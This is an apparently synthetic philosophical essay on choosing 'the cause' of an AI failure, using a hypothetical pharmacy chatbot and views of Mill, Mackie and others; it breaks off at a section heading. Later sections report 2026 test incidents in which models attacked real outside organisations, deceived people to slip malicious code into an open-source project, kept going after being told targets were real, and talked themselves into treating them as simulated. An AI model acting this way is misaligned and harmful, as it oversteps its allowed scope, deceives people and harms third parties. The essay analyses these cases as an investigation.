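# Choosing the cause of an AI failure among training, prompt, sampling and deployment

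## One harmful answer and its four necessary conditions

Causal selection is the practice of calling one or a few of the conditions behind an event "the cause" and treating the rest as background. A crash investigator who names a worn brake pad as the cause knows that the crash also required a wet road and a car going at some speed. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether any principle governs the choice, while courts have had to make it without a settled answer. The choice is awkward for AI failures because a harmful answer from a language model tends to require several conditions at once, each controlled by a different party.

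Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot on its website. A customer writes, in good faith, that a doctor has approved a double dose of a medicine, and asks when to take it. The chatbot replies with a dangerous dosing schedule. Training had left the model inclined to defer to users who say that a doctor has approved something, and the customer had made that claim. The model produces the dangerous schedule in only 2% of runs on that message, and this was one of those runs. The pharmacy had also switched off a check that blocks any answer with a dose above the maximum. If any one of these four conditions had been absent, the customer would not have seen the schedule.

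The pharmacy case is invented but plausible. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) presented five models with false medical claims in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of trials when it was in the user's opening message, and in 6.99% when the user raised it to dispute a correct answer from the model. The odds of endorsement were higher for users who claimed to be physicians than for laypeople, by a factor of 1.83 in the first setting and 2.62 in the second. These results make a figure of 2% for one particular message believable, but they cannot confirm it, because the percentages pool 500 medical questions and the pharmacy's customer only reports what a doctor said rather than claiming to be one. The benchmark *MedPRESS* (2026) includes a closely related case, in which a user wants a model to agree that taking two medicines together is fine even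 though both contain acetaminophen. The safe response is to decline to agree, since an accidental overdose can cause severe liver injury.

### Weights, prompts, sampling and deployment

The developer trains the model, the deployer (here the pharmacy) builds it into a product or service, and the user (here the customer) relies on it without changing it much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert survey, adapted these three roles from American and Australian government standards.

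The developer controls the weights, the numbers (usually billions) that are set during training and determine how a model responds to any input. A model can learn to defer to users without any engineer intending it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that people who rate a model's answers during training may reward agreeable ones over correct ones, and training then builds this habit into the weights. Its strength varies between models. Ping and colleagues found that when users challenged a correct answer, one model gave in 0.41% of the time and another 14.12%. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, a deployer can also retrain them and so gains some of the control.

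A prompt is the text that the model receives, and it usually has two parts. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed ahead of every conversation. The pharmacy writes it, and the customer usually doesn't see it. The user prompt is whatever the customer types. In the pharmacy case, "the prompt" means the customer's message, with the system prompt held constant. The pharmacy could still have made some difference by changing the system prompt. Ping and colleagues found that putting the verified medical answer there cut the rate of giving in to a false claim in the opening message from 3.73% to 1.34%.

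Sampling needs more explanation. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, as the developer of the Claude models explains in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the odds. If the model gives token i the score z_i, the probability of drawing it is

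p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the dangerous schedule depends on a single token that has a 2% chance of being sampled at temperature 1, and the only alternative is a harmless token with a 98% chance. The dangerous token's chance falls to about 0.04% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 12.5% at temperature 2.

The word "sampling" covers both a setting that somebody chooses and the random draw made under it. Who chooses the setting depends on the product. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can set any temperature it likes. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, requests to Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, return an error if they set a non-default temperature. The guide adds that even on earlier models, a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. In the pharmacy case, the necessary condition is the draw itself. The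 2% rate depends on the weights, the message and the settings together, and it is easy to miss in testing. Somebody who tried the customer's message ten times would have about a four in five chance of seeing no dangerous schedule.

Deployment settings cover the rest of the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces or content filters. The pharmacy's dose check is one such filter. Developers often recommend these controls but leave the deployer to run them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which documents an open-weight model, advises deployers to moderate outputs and keep human review for high-impact or irreversible decisions, but nothing in an open-weight release compels them to do so.

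### The but-for test

The but-for test is the usual way to find out whether a condition was causally relevant. A condition passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction for employment discrimination cases, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, tells jurors to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn, where both failures count as but-for causes.

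Engineers run the same test as an experiment. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an investigation in April 2026 into complaints about its coding tool. Staff removed lines from the system prompt to measure what each contributed, and found one line that was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation. An investigator of the pharmacy case could do the same.

| Condition | The one thing changed | Does the schedule reach the customer? |
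|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model without the habit of deferring to a reported doctor's approval | No |
| Prompt | The same request with no mention of a doctor | No |
| Sampling | A draw from the other 98% | No |
| Deployment | The dose check switched on | No |

Write H for the harm and W, P, S and D for the four conditions. The case then has a conjunctive structure:

H only if W and P and S and D.

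All four conditions held, and making any one of them false makes H false, so every condition passes the test. They are jointly necessary, meaning that each had to hold for the outcome to occur on that occasion. The formula gives no condition a larger part of H than any other, which is one reason to be wary of causal shares, numbers meant to express how much of an outcome is due to each condition.

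Whether all four conditions are necessary depends on how the outcome is defined and on an assumption about the random draw. The outcome here is that the schedule reaches the customer. If it were only that the model generated the schedule, the dose check would drop out of the list, because an output filter acts after the model has written the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* similarly notes that one can describe a single act of driving in many ways, and that a negligence claim has to tie the injury to the speeding rather than to the make of the car. As for the draw, changing the weights or the message also changes the probabilities, so the random number that selected the dangerous schedule would select a different answer. The table assumes that this answer is harmless.

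The but-for test is known to fail when either of two conditions alone would have produced the harm. If the customer had written that a doctor and a pharmacist had both approved the dose, and either claim alone was enough to sway the model, removing either one would leave the harm in place, so neither would count as a cause. The standard legal example is two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. Some legal theorists therefore ask instead whether the condition was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was together sufficient for the harm. Each huntsman's shot passes this test. The pharmacy case is designed to avoid the problem, and all four of its conditions pass both tests, so the argument over selection can go ahead without settling which test is better.

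A more serious objection is that far too many conditions pass the test. The customer would also not have seen the schedule if their phone had been broken, if the pharmacy had never opened a website, or if chemists had never made the medicine, so listing only four conditions is already a selection. These four are included because a party to the service could change, or at least record, each of them.

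### Three questions about the same condition

People who argue over what caused an AI failure are often answering different questions. One is whether a condition was a cause at all. All four conditions here pass the but-for test, so each was a cause. The other questions are whether a condition was *the* cause and who is to blame.

The phrase "the cause" can be misread as "the only cause". *The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) compares it to "the dog", which picks out the most salient dog around without implying that there are no others. People also select several causes together. When four movers carry a piano upstairs, people count each mover's effort as a cause and the staircase as background. An investigator could likewise name both the weights and the missing check as causes and leave out the draw and the message, but this would still be causal selection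 and would need a reason.

Blame is a separate question from the other two. The random draw was a cause, but nobody can be held responsible for it, since modern law holds only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible. The customer's message was also a cause, but the customer wrote it honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers, for example, are responsible for wrongs that their employees commit, and an insurer takes on a risk by contract. A pharmacy that had promised to compensate customers for bad advice would owe the money even if everyone agreed that training was the cause.

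### What depends on the choice

Even if all four conditions were necessary, the choice of which to call the cause has practical consequences, beginning with the repair. Somebody who names the weights will ask the developer to retrain the model, which is slow but would protect every other business that uses it. Somebody who names the deployment will ask the pharmacy to switch its check back on. That takes a minute and catches excessive doses that have nothing to do with doctors, but it protects only the pharmacy's own customers. If people name the message, they might add a notice asking customers to send in the prescription. If they name the draw, they may decide that they were unlucky and do nothing.

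This last conclusion can be badly wrong. In August and September 2025 users complained of erratic answers from Claude. Because of one fault, the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, which from outside looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in the software that serves the model, including one in the code that selects tokens, and repaired that software. The April 2026 case was closer to the pharmacy's. Anthropic had found its new model too wordy and had worked on the problem through training, prompts and the product's interface. When the quality of the model's code fell, the company named a single line in the system prompt as the cause and deleted it, while acknowledging that the line did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Anthropic thus described several changes acting together and singled out one.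 That choice was sensible because a line of text is easy to remove, but it does not show that the line contributed more than the other prompt changes.

Incident records also depend on which cause is chosen, partly because investigators can only name a cause if someone kept evidence of it. Ezell and colleagues describe a public database in which a chatbot's offensive remarks were attributed to "distributional bias", a label too broad to show whether, for instance, poor instructions to human raters caused them. They want incident reports to give the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random draws), and developers and deployers to keep full logs of prompts and outputs for investigators. If the pharmacy records "model error" and nobody logged the state of the dose check, the deployment is excluded as a possible cause before anyone has considered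 it. In a 2025 draft of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the European Union asked companies to report a root cause analysis after a serious incident, but at the time of the paper it had not said how to conduct one.

Liability is less uniform. Sometimes the law does not require a single cause. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, a worker's race or sex need only be one but-for cause of the employer's decision, not the main one. In other cases, who pays depends on which cause is selected. An insurer covers only losses caused by the kinds of event the policy names, such as fire or flood. If a policy covered software faults but excluded the policyholder's own configuration choices, the pharmacy and its insurer would have opposing interests in which of the two was selected as the cause. Courts also decline to impose liability for causes they consider too remote. A doctor whose carelessness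 over contraception led to a birth is not liable for a murder the child later commits, even though the murder would not have happened without that carelessness.

### The candidate answers

There are several rules for choosing "the" cause. In the 1840s, John Stuart Mill argued that no condition deserves the title, since each is equally a cause and people choose among them arbitrarily (the egalitarian view). J. L. Mackie held that the cause is the condition that makes the difference within a background fixed by the question. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré looked for an abnormal condition, one that departs from how things usually go or ought to go. They equally accepted a free and deliberate act as the cause, and treated such acts as different from all other conditions. A more practical rule is to choose the condition that somebody could have changed.

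## Mill's denial that any one condition is the cause

Mill set out his argument in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843). He wanted a notion of cause that science could use, so he defined the cause of an event as whatever the event invariably follows. By this definition, something that could happen without the effect following is at most part of the cause.

A single condition almost never meets this standard. Mill's first example is a person who dies after eating a certain dish and would have lived without it. Eating the dish need not always lead to death, although people say it was the cause. Death follows invariably only from some combination of conditions, such as eating the dish with a particular constitution, in a particular state of health and perhaps in certain weather. Every part of the combination was indispensable, so Mill concluded that the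 real cause was the whole combination, and that we have "no right to give the name of cause to one of them".

Mill also tried to explain why people single out one condition anyway. Eating the dish was an event, whereas the person's constitution was a state that might have lasted for years. Because the event came last and the effect began at once, the event looks more closely tied to the death than the other conditions, which Mill thought was an illusion. If a man takes mercury, goes outdoors and catches cold, people blame the air, but the accurate statement is that he caught cold from exposure to the air while under the effect of mercury.

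People don't always name the last condition as the cause. The Crown's assent is the final step in making a bill law, but Mill observed that nobody any longer regards it as the main one. When a chairman's casting vote carries a measure, people sometimes call him the cause of all its effects. They do this to stress his responsibility, not because they think his vote counted for more than anyone else's. When an army is caught by surprise because a sentinel has left his post, people name his absence as the cause, meaning only that the surprise would not have happened if he had been there.

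Mill's fullest example is a stone that sinks in water. It is correct to say that the stone sank because of the earth, because it was close enough for the earth's attraction to prevail, or because it was denser than water. Mill wrote that almost any condition can be called the cause, "according to the purpose of our immediate discourse". He took this "capricious" selection as the best evidence that the distinction between a cause and the other conditions has no scientific ground.

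Mill first argues from the definition of a cause that no single condition is the whole cause. That is true, but someone can call the missing dose check "the cause" without thinking that it was enough on its own. Mill's second argument is that people choose different conditions as the cause, so their choices have no basis. He needs this argument to show that selection is unprincipled, and his critics have attacked it.

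### The four conditions on Mill's view

On Mill's view, the weights, the message, the draw and the missing check are together the cause of the customer seeing the dangerous schedule. Strictly, the cause also includes a working phone and much else, but Mill would let a speaker leave these unsaid. The draw must be included because the other three conditions alone lead to the schedule only 2% of the time, and Mill's definition requires the effect to follow every time.

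People who name the last event as the cause would also pick the sampling draw, since the weights and the missing check were already in place and the message came before the draw. That finding would be unhelpful, because nobody can repair a draw that is over. The missing check resembles Mill's absent sentinel. Mill held that an absence produces nothing and only fails to prevent an effect, and he suggested grouping all such conditions under one phrase, "the absence of preventing or counteracting causes". An incident report that did this would obscure the missing check, which is the one condition the pharmacy could fix in a minute.

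Mill's position differs slightly from the egalitarian view, on which each condition is a cause in its own right. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism* (2024), Bebb and Beebee describe a comparison by the philosopher Alex Kaiserman, in which Alice and Bob surround a tree by holding hands, although neither of them surrounds it alone. On Mill's view, the four conditions likewise caused the harm together, while each was only among the causes. The difference hardly matters for causal selection, since on either view no condition has a better claim than the others to be called the cause.

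David Lewis took the egalitarian view in his 1973 paper "Causation", which analysed causes in terms of what would have happened without them. He noted that people single out causes that are abnormal, or under human control, or that they think good or bad, but he wrote, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He wanted to settle what makes something one of the causes at all. He gave no argument that the principles were bad, though his refusal to discuss them is sometimes read as a dismissal. Hanley points out in *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?* (2022) that Lewis said in a footnote that he would be open to an account of selection much like Hart and Honoré's.

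### Does variation make the choice arbitrary?

A choice can vary because nothing governs it or because the right choice depends on the circumstances. Which hospital is nearest, for example, depends on where a person is standing, but there is a right answer for each place. Mill's stone seems to be a similar case, since the right cause to name depends on the question. Density explains why stones sink while wood floats. The earth's attraction doesn't explain that difference, because it acts on both, though it would answer a different question.

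Mill partly concedes that the choice of cause depends on the speaker's purpose when he says that people call the casting vote the cause of a decision because they want to stress the voter's responsibility. If purposes explain why people pick different causes, the question is whether someone with a given purpose can choose well or badly. Hart and Honoré thought they could avoid this question by tracing the variation to a single rule about abnormal conditions, which gives different answers in different settings. Hanley accepts that purposes matter but argues that we can still assess the choices.

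One example is the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a chemical plant released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people and permanently injured hundreds of thousands. Investigators focused on a worker who, during routine cleaning, did not insert a device that would have kept water out of the chemical tanks if a valve failed. A valve leaked, water poured into a tank of methyl isocyanate, and the reaction sent tons of the chemical into the air. These events are proximate causes, meaning that they were close to the disaster in time and place.

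Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, considers the systemic causes, which are lasting features of the plant's design and organisation, more important. To save money, the operators had disabled safety devices, including early warning alarms and tank refrigeration. The equipment for neutralising escaped gas could handle only much smaller releases. Nobody had acted on the safety audits, and alarms went off so often in normal operation that workers could not recognise a real one.

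Both sides accept the same list of causes and disagree only about which matter most. Hanley argues that Leveson, whose purpose is to prevent disasters, has reasons that other people can check, though a follower of Mill might put the disagreement down to taste. A particular slip by a worker is unlikely, hard to foresee and hard to stop, and it leads to disaster only if many other things have gone wrong. The plant's poor design and management, by contrast, made a disaster likely whichever slip came first. Hanley describes this difference using the philosopher James Woodward's notion of stability. A cause is more stable if it would still bring about its effect in a wider range of circumstances. Hanley adds that better management would make slips both rarer and less dangerous.

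In the pharmacy case, the sampling draw is an unstable cause because it did harm only in combination with that message, that model and the missing check. Without the check, the system would have let through an excessive dose whatever the customer had written and whichever draw had produced it. Someone who wants to prevent the next overdose therefore has good reason to select the missing check as the cause, but someone reconstructing that particular conversation would begin with the message and the output, much as accident investigators begin by tracing the events nearest to the accident.

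Stability can't be the only standard for choosing a cause, because the most stable cause of the Bhopal disaster was the existence of the plant. Hanley answers that engineers like Leveson have to make plants safer without closing them, and that closure is a serious option for anyone without this constraint. Likewise, removing a chatbot would prevent its bad advice more reliably than any filter. So whether a choice of cause is good depends on both the purpose of the inquiry and the options available. Hanley shows that people can assess the choice once they have settled both, but he has no general method for deciding which purpose an inquiry ought to have, so Mill's doubts still apply there.

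Hanley also warns that companies trying to escape responsibility would welcome the claim that nobody has the right to single out a cause. That is a reason to examine Mill's argument closely, but not evidence that it fails.

### Regular patterns in ordinary judgments

Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2025), also denies that people without Leveson's expertise or stated aim select causes at whim. In experiments, ordinary people select causes in fairly regular ways. If an effect needs two conditions, as a forest fire may need both lightning and dry leaves, people favour the rarer one, or the one that breaks a rule. If either condition would have been enough, they instead favour the more usual one. The pharmacy case is like the forest fire because it needed all of its conditions.

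The philosopher Thomas Icard and his colleagues proposed a formula that reproduces both patterns. It combines how necessary a condition is for the effect with how often it would be sufficient. Where an effect needs exactly two conditions, C and A, and neither affects the other, the score for C is

1 − P(C) + P(A) × P(C),

where P(C) and P(A) are the probabilities that each is present. Suppose lightning is present 10% of the time and dry leaves 90%. Lightning then scores 0.99 and the leaves score 0.19, although the fire needed both.

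The formula doesn't always predict people's explanations correctly. Woodward discusses an experiment in which participants watched animations of two balls rolling towards a third. The third ball went through a gate only if both of the others reached it, and blockers sometimes stopped them. When the blockers stopped both balls, the formula predicted that people would explain the failure by citing the ball that usually got stopped, but participants chose each ball half the time.

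Regularity alone would not refute Mill, since a manager could regularly blame the newest employee without good reason. Woodward therefore looks for a rationale, and one candidate is that people tend to select the condition it would be best to change. This also gives him a way to criticise their choices. Suppose malnutrition leaves a patient open to many infections and one of them kills her. A coroner will very likely record the infection as the cause. But another infection might have killed her if that one had not, and Woodward thinks there is much to be said for naming the malnutrition instead. He knows of no experiments on what people choose in such cases. But if the coroner's choice can be a poor one for preventing deaths, then selecting a cause is not simply a matter of whim.

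On another point Woodward is closer to Mill and Lewis, because he thinks that some causal judgments involve no selection. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, regardless of who throws rocks more often or who had permission. Billy's throw isn't a background condition, since it contributed nothing. For the claim about frequency, Woodward cites then-unpublished experiments with simulated collisions. He also gives the example of a poison, whose chance of killing someone who swallows it does not depend on how many people swallow it. Likewise, the 2% figure in the pharmacy case stays the same whether the pharmacy receives that message once a year or a thousand times a day.

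### The neighbour, the Queen and the houseplant

If some causal judgments are free of selection, that would help with a worry that Bebb and Beebee raise. In their example, Jack promises to water his neighbour Jon's houseplant while Jon is on holiday, but he forgets and watches television, and the plant dies. The Queen, who has never heard of Jon, also watches television that day. The plant would have lived if she had watered it, so her failure passes the but-for test as Jack's does. Yet it seems natural to say that only Jack's failure caused the plant's death.

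The main difference between Jack and the Queen is that Jack made a promise. If she had made it instead, people would presumably have named her failure as the cause, even if both of them had spent the day exactly as before. So if people are right to name Jack's failure, and are using the word "cause" correctly, what caused the plant's death depends partly on human rules. Many philosophers believe that causation is a natural relation, which, like one event coming before another, holds regardless of anyone's interests. Bebb and Beebee point out that these philosophers are wrong if the ordinary concept of cause is selective and causation is whatever that concept picks out.

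The Queen example has a parallel in an AI investigation. The maker of the customer's phone could have built in a filter for excessive doses but did not. That omission also passes the but-for test, and only expectations about whose job it is to check doses seem to keep it out of the incident report.

An egalitarian can reply that people's selective judgments are mistakes, perhaps because the wish to blame someone leads them to exaggerate that person's part. Alternatively, people may believe that the Queen's failure was a cause but avoid saying so because it would suggest that she had done something wrong. The experiments that Bebb and Beebee review have mixed results. Randolph Clarke and colleagues told some participants that a road collision had many causes. This did not change how much rule-breaking influenced their answers, though 38% agreed at least slightly that a driver who had broken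 no rule was a cause. In a study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer that it happened because both had logged on, over 90% did. That result fits Mill's view, but Bebb and Beebee call the evidence as a whole "far from conclusive".

Woodward rejects the worry's assumption that there is a single concept of cause, which either includes norms or leaves them out. He thinks there are several, which answer different questions about the same facts. One question is whether the plant would have lived if the Queen had watered it, and the answer doesn't depend on promises. Another is whose behaviour it would be best to change, and the promise does matter to that answer. Once the question is specified, an answer can be objectively correct or incorrect.

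This won't fully satisfy Bebb and Beebee, who want to know which notion the ordinary word "cause" expresses, but an investigator can manage without knowing. The pharmacy's promises and legal interests have no bearing on whether the schedule would have reached the customer with the dose check switched on.

### What survives of Mill's argument

Mill was right that the causal facts alone do not single out one condition as the cause. Anyone who names the missing check is also relying on something else, such as the aim of preventing another overdose or a view about who had a duty to check doses. Mill was wrong to treat such aims and views as arbitrary, because people can state them and argue over them.

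A finding about "the cause" is therefore incomplete until its author states the standard it rests on. If the pharmacy reports only that the missing check was the cause, anyone who would rather name the weights may dispute the finding. The pharmacy could instead report that, of the things it controls, switching the check back on would prevent the most overdoses. Someone who thinks the developer should retrain the model can agree with all of that and still argue that the report should have considered other businesses' customers too.

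## Mackie's causal field and deployment settings as background

Like Mill, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that a single condition is rarely enough to produce its effect. But he believed that investigators who name one condition as the cause are making a definite claim, and he tried to work out what that claim is. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) begins with a house fire that experts trace to an electrical short-circuit. The experts know that the short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. They also know that it wasn't sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right place.

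### INUS conditions

According to Mackie, the experts mean that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the fire. The set also included the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and these would not have produced the fire without the short-circuit. The set was not necessary, since fires can start in other ways. Mackie called the short-circuit an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result.

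More formally, A is an INUS condition of a result P if there are some X and Y such that

P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y,

and neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. X stands for the other members of the set, and Y for all the other ways in which P could come about. A fire expert can know that the short-circuit was an INUS condition without being able to list everything in X or Y.

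In the pharmacy case, let A be the missing dose check. X consists of the weights, the customer's message and the draw. Y covers other ways an overdose can occur, such as a model misplacing a decimal point in reply to an ordinary question. If the result is simply that a customer sees a dose above the maximum, and the check would catch every such dose, then these other ways also require the check to be missing. The missing check is then necessary for the result, as the yellow fever virus is for yellow fever. Mackie allowed for this by saying that a cause is "at least" an INUS condition.

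Someone who says that A caused P also claims that A and X were both present, and that no other sufficient set was present without A. Each part can be challenged. A log showing that the dose check was running that day would refute the claim that its absence caused the harm. Proof that the check had a fault and would have let this answer through would also refute it, because the other three conditions would then have been enough to cause the harm even with the check running.

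Mackie developed the theory in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974). *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) states the book's version with "non-redundant" in place of "necessary". Mackie's book also gives a simpler account of the ordinary idea of a cause, which is close to the but-for test. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* summarises a cause in this sense as a condition that was "necessary in the circumstances".

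None of this selects one condition in the pharmacy case, because all four are at least INUS conditions. Mackie needed a second idea, the causal field, to select one.

### The causal field

Mackie credited the idea of a causal field to John Anderson, his teacher in Sydney, who had used it in a 1938 paper to deal with difficulties in Mill's theory. A causal field is the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. The effect occurs in some of these cases and not others, and the cause has to separate the two groups. Anything present in every case can't do this, so it is background.

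Suppose a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation. If we ask why he developed it now and not earlier, the field is his life, and the radiation may be the cause because it distinguishes the later period from the earlier one. If we ask why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the field is men exposed to radiation, so the exposure cannot be the cause. The cause may be something in his constitution. The same illness thus has two causes, each correct relative to its own field.

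Mackie concluded that "A caused P" is usually short for "A caused P in relation to the field F". This also explains why nobody lists every condition that an event required. The house fire would not have occurred if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the earth just after the short-circuit, but such an explosion is outside the field the experts are examining.

It isn't always clear what belongs to a field. The fire experts want to know why this house caught fire on this occasion and not on others, so the field is the history of the house. If the house were defined by all its features, the inflammable material would be part of the field and could not be a cause. Mackie therefore defined the house by only some of its relatively permanent features. He admitted that whether a feature counts as part of the field or as a possible cause is "in general an arbitrary matter", although it can't be both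 at once. Anyone who names a feature of the house as a cause implies that it would still have been the same house without that feature.

### Two fields for the pharmacy

The pharmacy might ask why its service gave a dangerous answer to this request when it answers most requests safely. If the causal field is the service as configured, the dose check is off in every case, so the message and the sampling draw can explain the difference but the missing check cannot. The weights are also the same in every case, so this field excludes the developer's contribution from the possible causes as well as the pharmacy's.

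A regulator might instead ask why this chatbot showed a customer an overdose when other pharmacies' chatbots do not. If the causal field is pharmacy chatbots, some of which have a working dose check, then this chatbot's lack of one can be the cause.

| Field | The same throughout | Can be the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of this message on the service as configured | Weights, message, missing check | Draw |
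| All requests to the service as configured | Weights, missing check | Message, draw |
| This service since its launch, with one model | Weights | Message, draw, missing check |
| Pharmacy chatbots | None of the four | Any of the four |

The second and third fields are easy to confuse because people might call either one "this service". The pharmacy switched the check off at some point, so the check's absence marks a difference within the life of the service, as the radiation did within the man's life. Adding "as configured" to the field's description excludes that difference. The service would still have been the same one with the check on, so its identity does not require treating the setting as part of the field.

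Most of these fields leave more than one candidate cause. Mackie accepted this because he did not think his analysis, or ordinary speech, required every result to have a unique cause.

There is evidence that people's judgments follow a similar pattern. The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick, in "Causes versus Enabling Conditions" (1991), tried to explain why people say that a faulty part caused a plane crash but do not say that gravity did, although the crash needed both. They proposed that people have a set of cases in mind, which they called the focal set, and compare how often the effect occurs with and without each condition:

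ΔP = P(effect | condition present) − P(effect | condition absent).

If the condition is present in every case in the set, the second probability is undefined and there is no comparison to make. In two experiments, Cheng and Novick found that people did not call a condition a cause when it was constant in the set they had in mind. People treated it as an enabling condition if it made a difference in some other set. So a pharmacist who thinks only of the pharmacy's own chatbot may sincerely overlook the dose check. The experiments don't show that this is the right set of cases to think about. (A change in the comparison class can also change the numbers for conditions that do vary, which is a separate matter.)

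### The AISI runs of July 2026

Several settings were constant in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it gave seven models a security challenge on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. To measure the most that the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse.

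In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A person spotted the code, the attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

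If the field is these 122 runs, the internet access and the missing classifiers cannot explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 did not. Only the model, the task and the sampling draw can. The figures suggest that the model mattered, but the comparison of 17 actions with two is weak evidence. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes that these are counts, not rates, and that AISI did not establish that the two models ran under matching conditions. Most of the actions also came from one long sequence by a single agent (a model working through a task by itself).

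Counting runs is better. Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. But these rates don't isolate the effect of the model, because the task varied. In some runs, AISI had made a mistake in the prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour but does not fully explain it, since some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

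Later tests held more of this constant. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the episode many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. With the starting point held fixed as part of the causal field, the choice of model made a large difference. Sampling also mattered, because Mythos 5 did not begin the attack in the other 17%. These rates apply only to that starting point, which came from a run that had already gone some way towards the attack. They do not show how often any of these models would misbehave in a fresh test.

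AISI varied the information it gave Mythos 5. The model continued even after AISI repeatedly told it that the targets were real people with no connection to the test. That makes it less plausible that ignorance about the targets made the difference, although the model's reasoning often treated them as simulated anyway.

These results compare runs with the same settings, so they don't show what would have happened under other settings. Without internet access, no agent could have contacted anyone outside, so the access passes the but-for test in all 10 runs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Given the unrestricted access and the missing classifiers, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". His comment doesn't conflict with the evidence about Mythos 5, because he was comparing AISI's test with one that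 had better safeguards.

### The misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

Models from Anthropic and Meta also entered the systems of outside organisations during tests in 2026, but these companies named the test environment as the cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers six runs by three Claude models in environments supplied by the testing company Irregular. The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings.

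A Meta spokesperson, whom Willison quotes from CNN, similarly attributed Meta's incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". NPR (2026) reported that Irregular set up the test environments for both Meta and Anthropic, and described the two incidents as being of the same nature. In both, the models used a connection that was already open, whereas in OpenAI's July 2026 case the models broke out of a closed environment.

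The open connection let the models do much the same thing in both cases, but it was background in the AISI runs and the cause in Anthropic's account because the two causal fields differ. Anthropic was comparing its tests with tests that worked as intended, in which the model has no connection, so an open connection is a difference within that field. AISI intended its models to have access, so the connection was part of its plan. Anthropic drew this contrast itself in a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

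Anthropic's first post can also support a different answer. If the causal field is limited to tests in which the connection was open by mistake, the misconfiguration is background and the models' behaviour can be the cause. The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautioned that this was not a controlled comparison, and the models were working on different challenges. Anthropic also did not report how many runs had an open connection but caused no harm, so readers cannot judge how often a connected model would attack an outside system.

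By the end of August, Anthropic had broadened its diagnosis from a failure of operational security to include two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The misconfiguration was still just as much a cause, but Anthropic was now also asking why a model that finds itself connected to the internet would attack someone, which the connection can't explain.

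The misconfiguration can also be the effect to be explained. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable" and argued for federal testing standards. Some industries that test dangerous products have binding standards. If the causal field is all industries that test such products, the lack of standards for AI tests may be the cause of the misconfiguration.

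### Does whoever chooses the field choose the cause?

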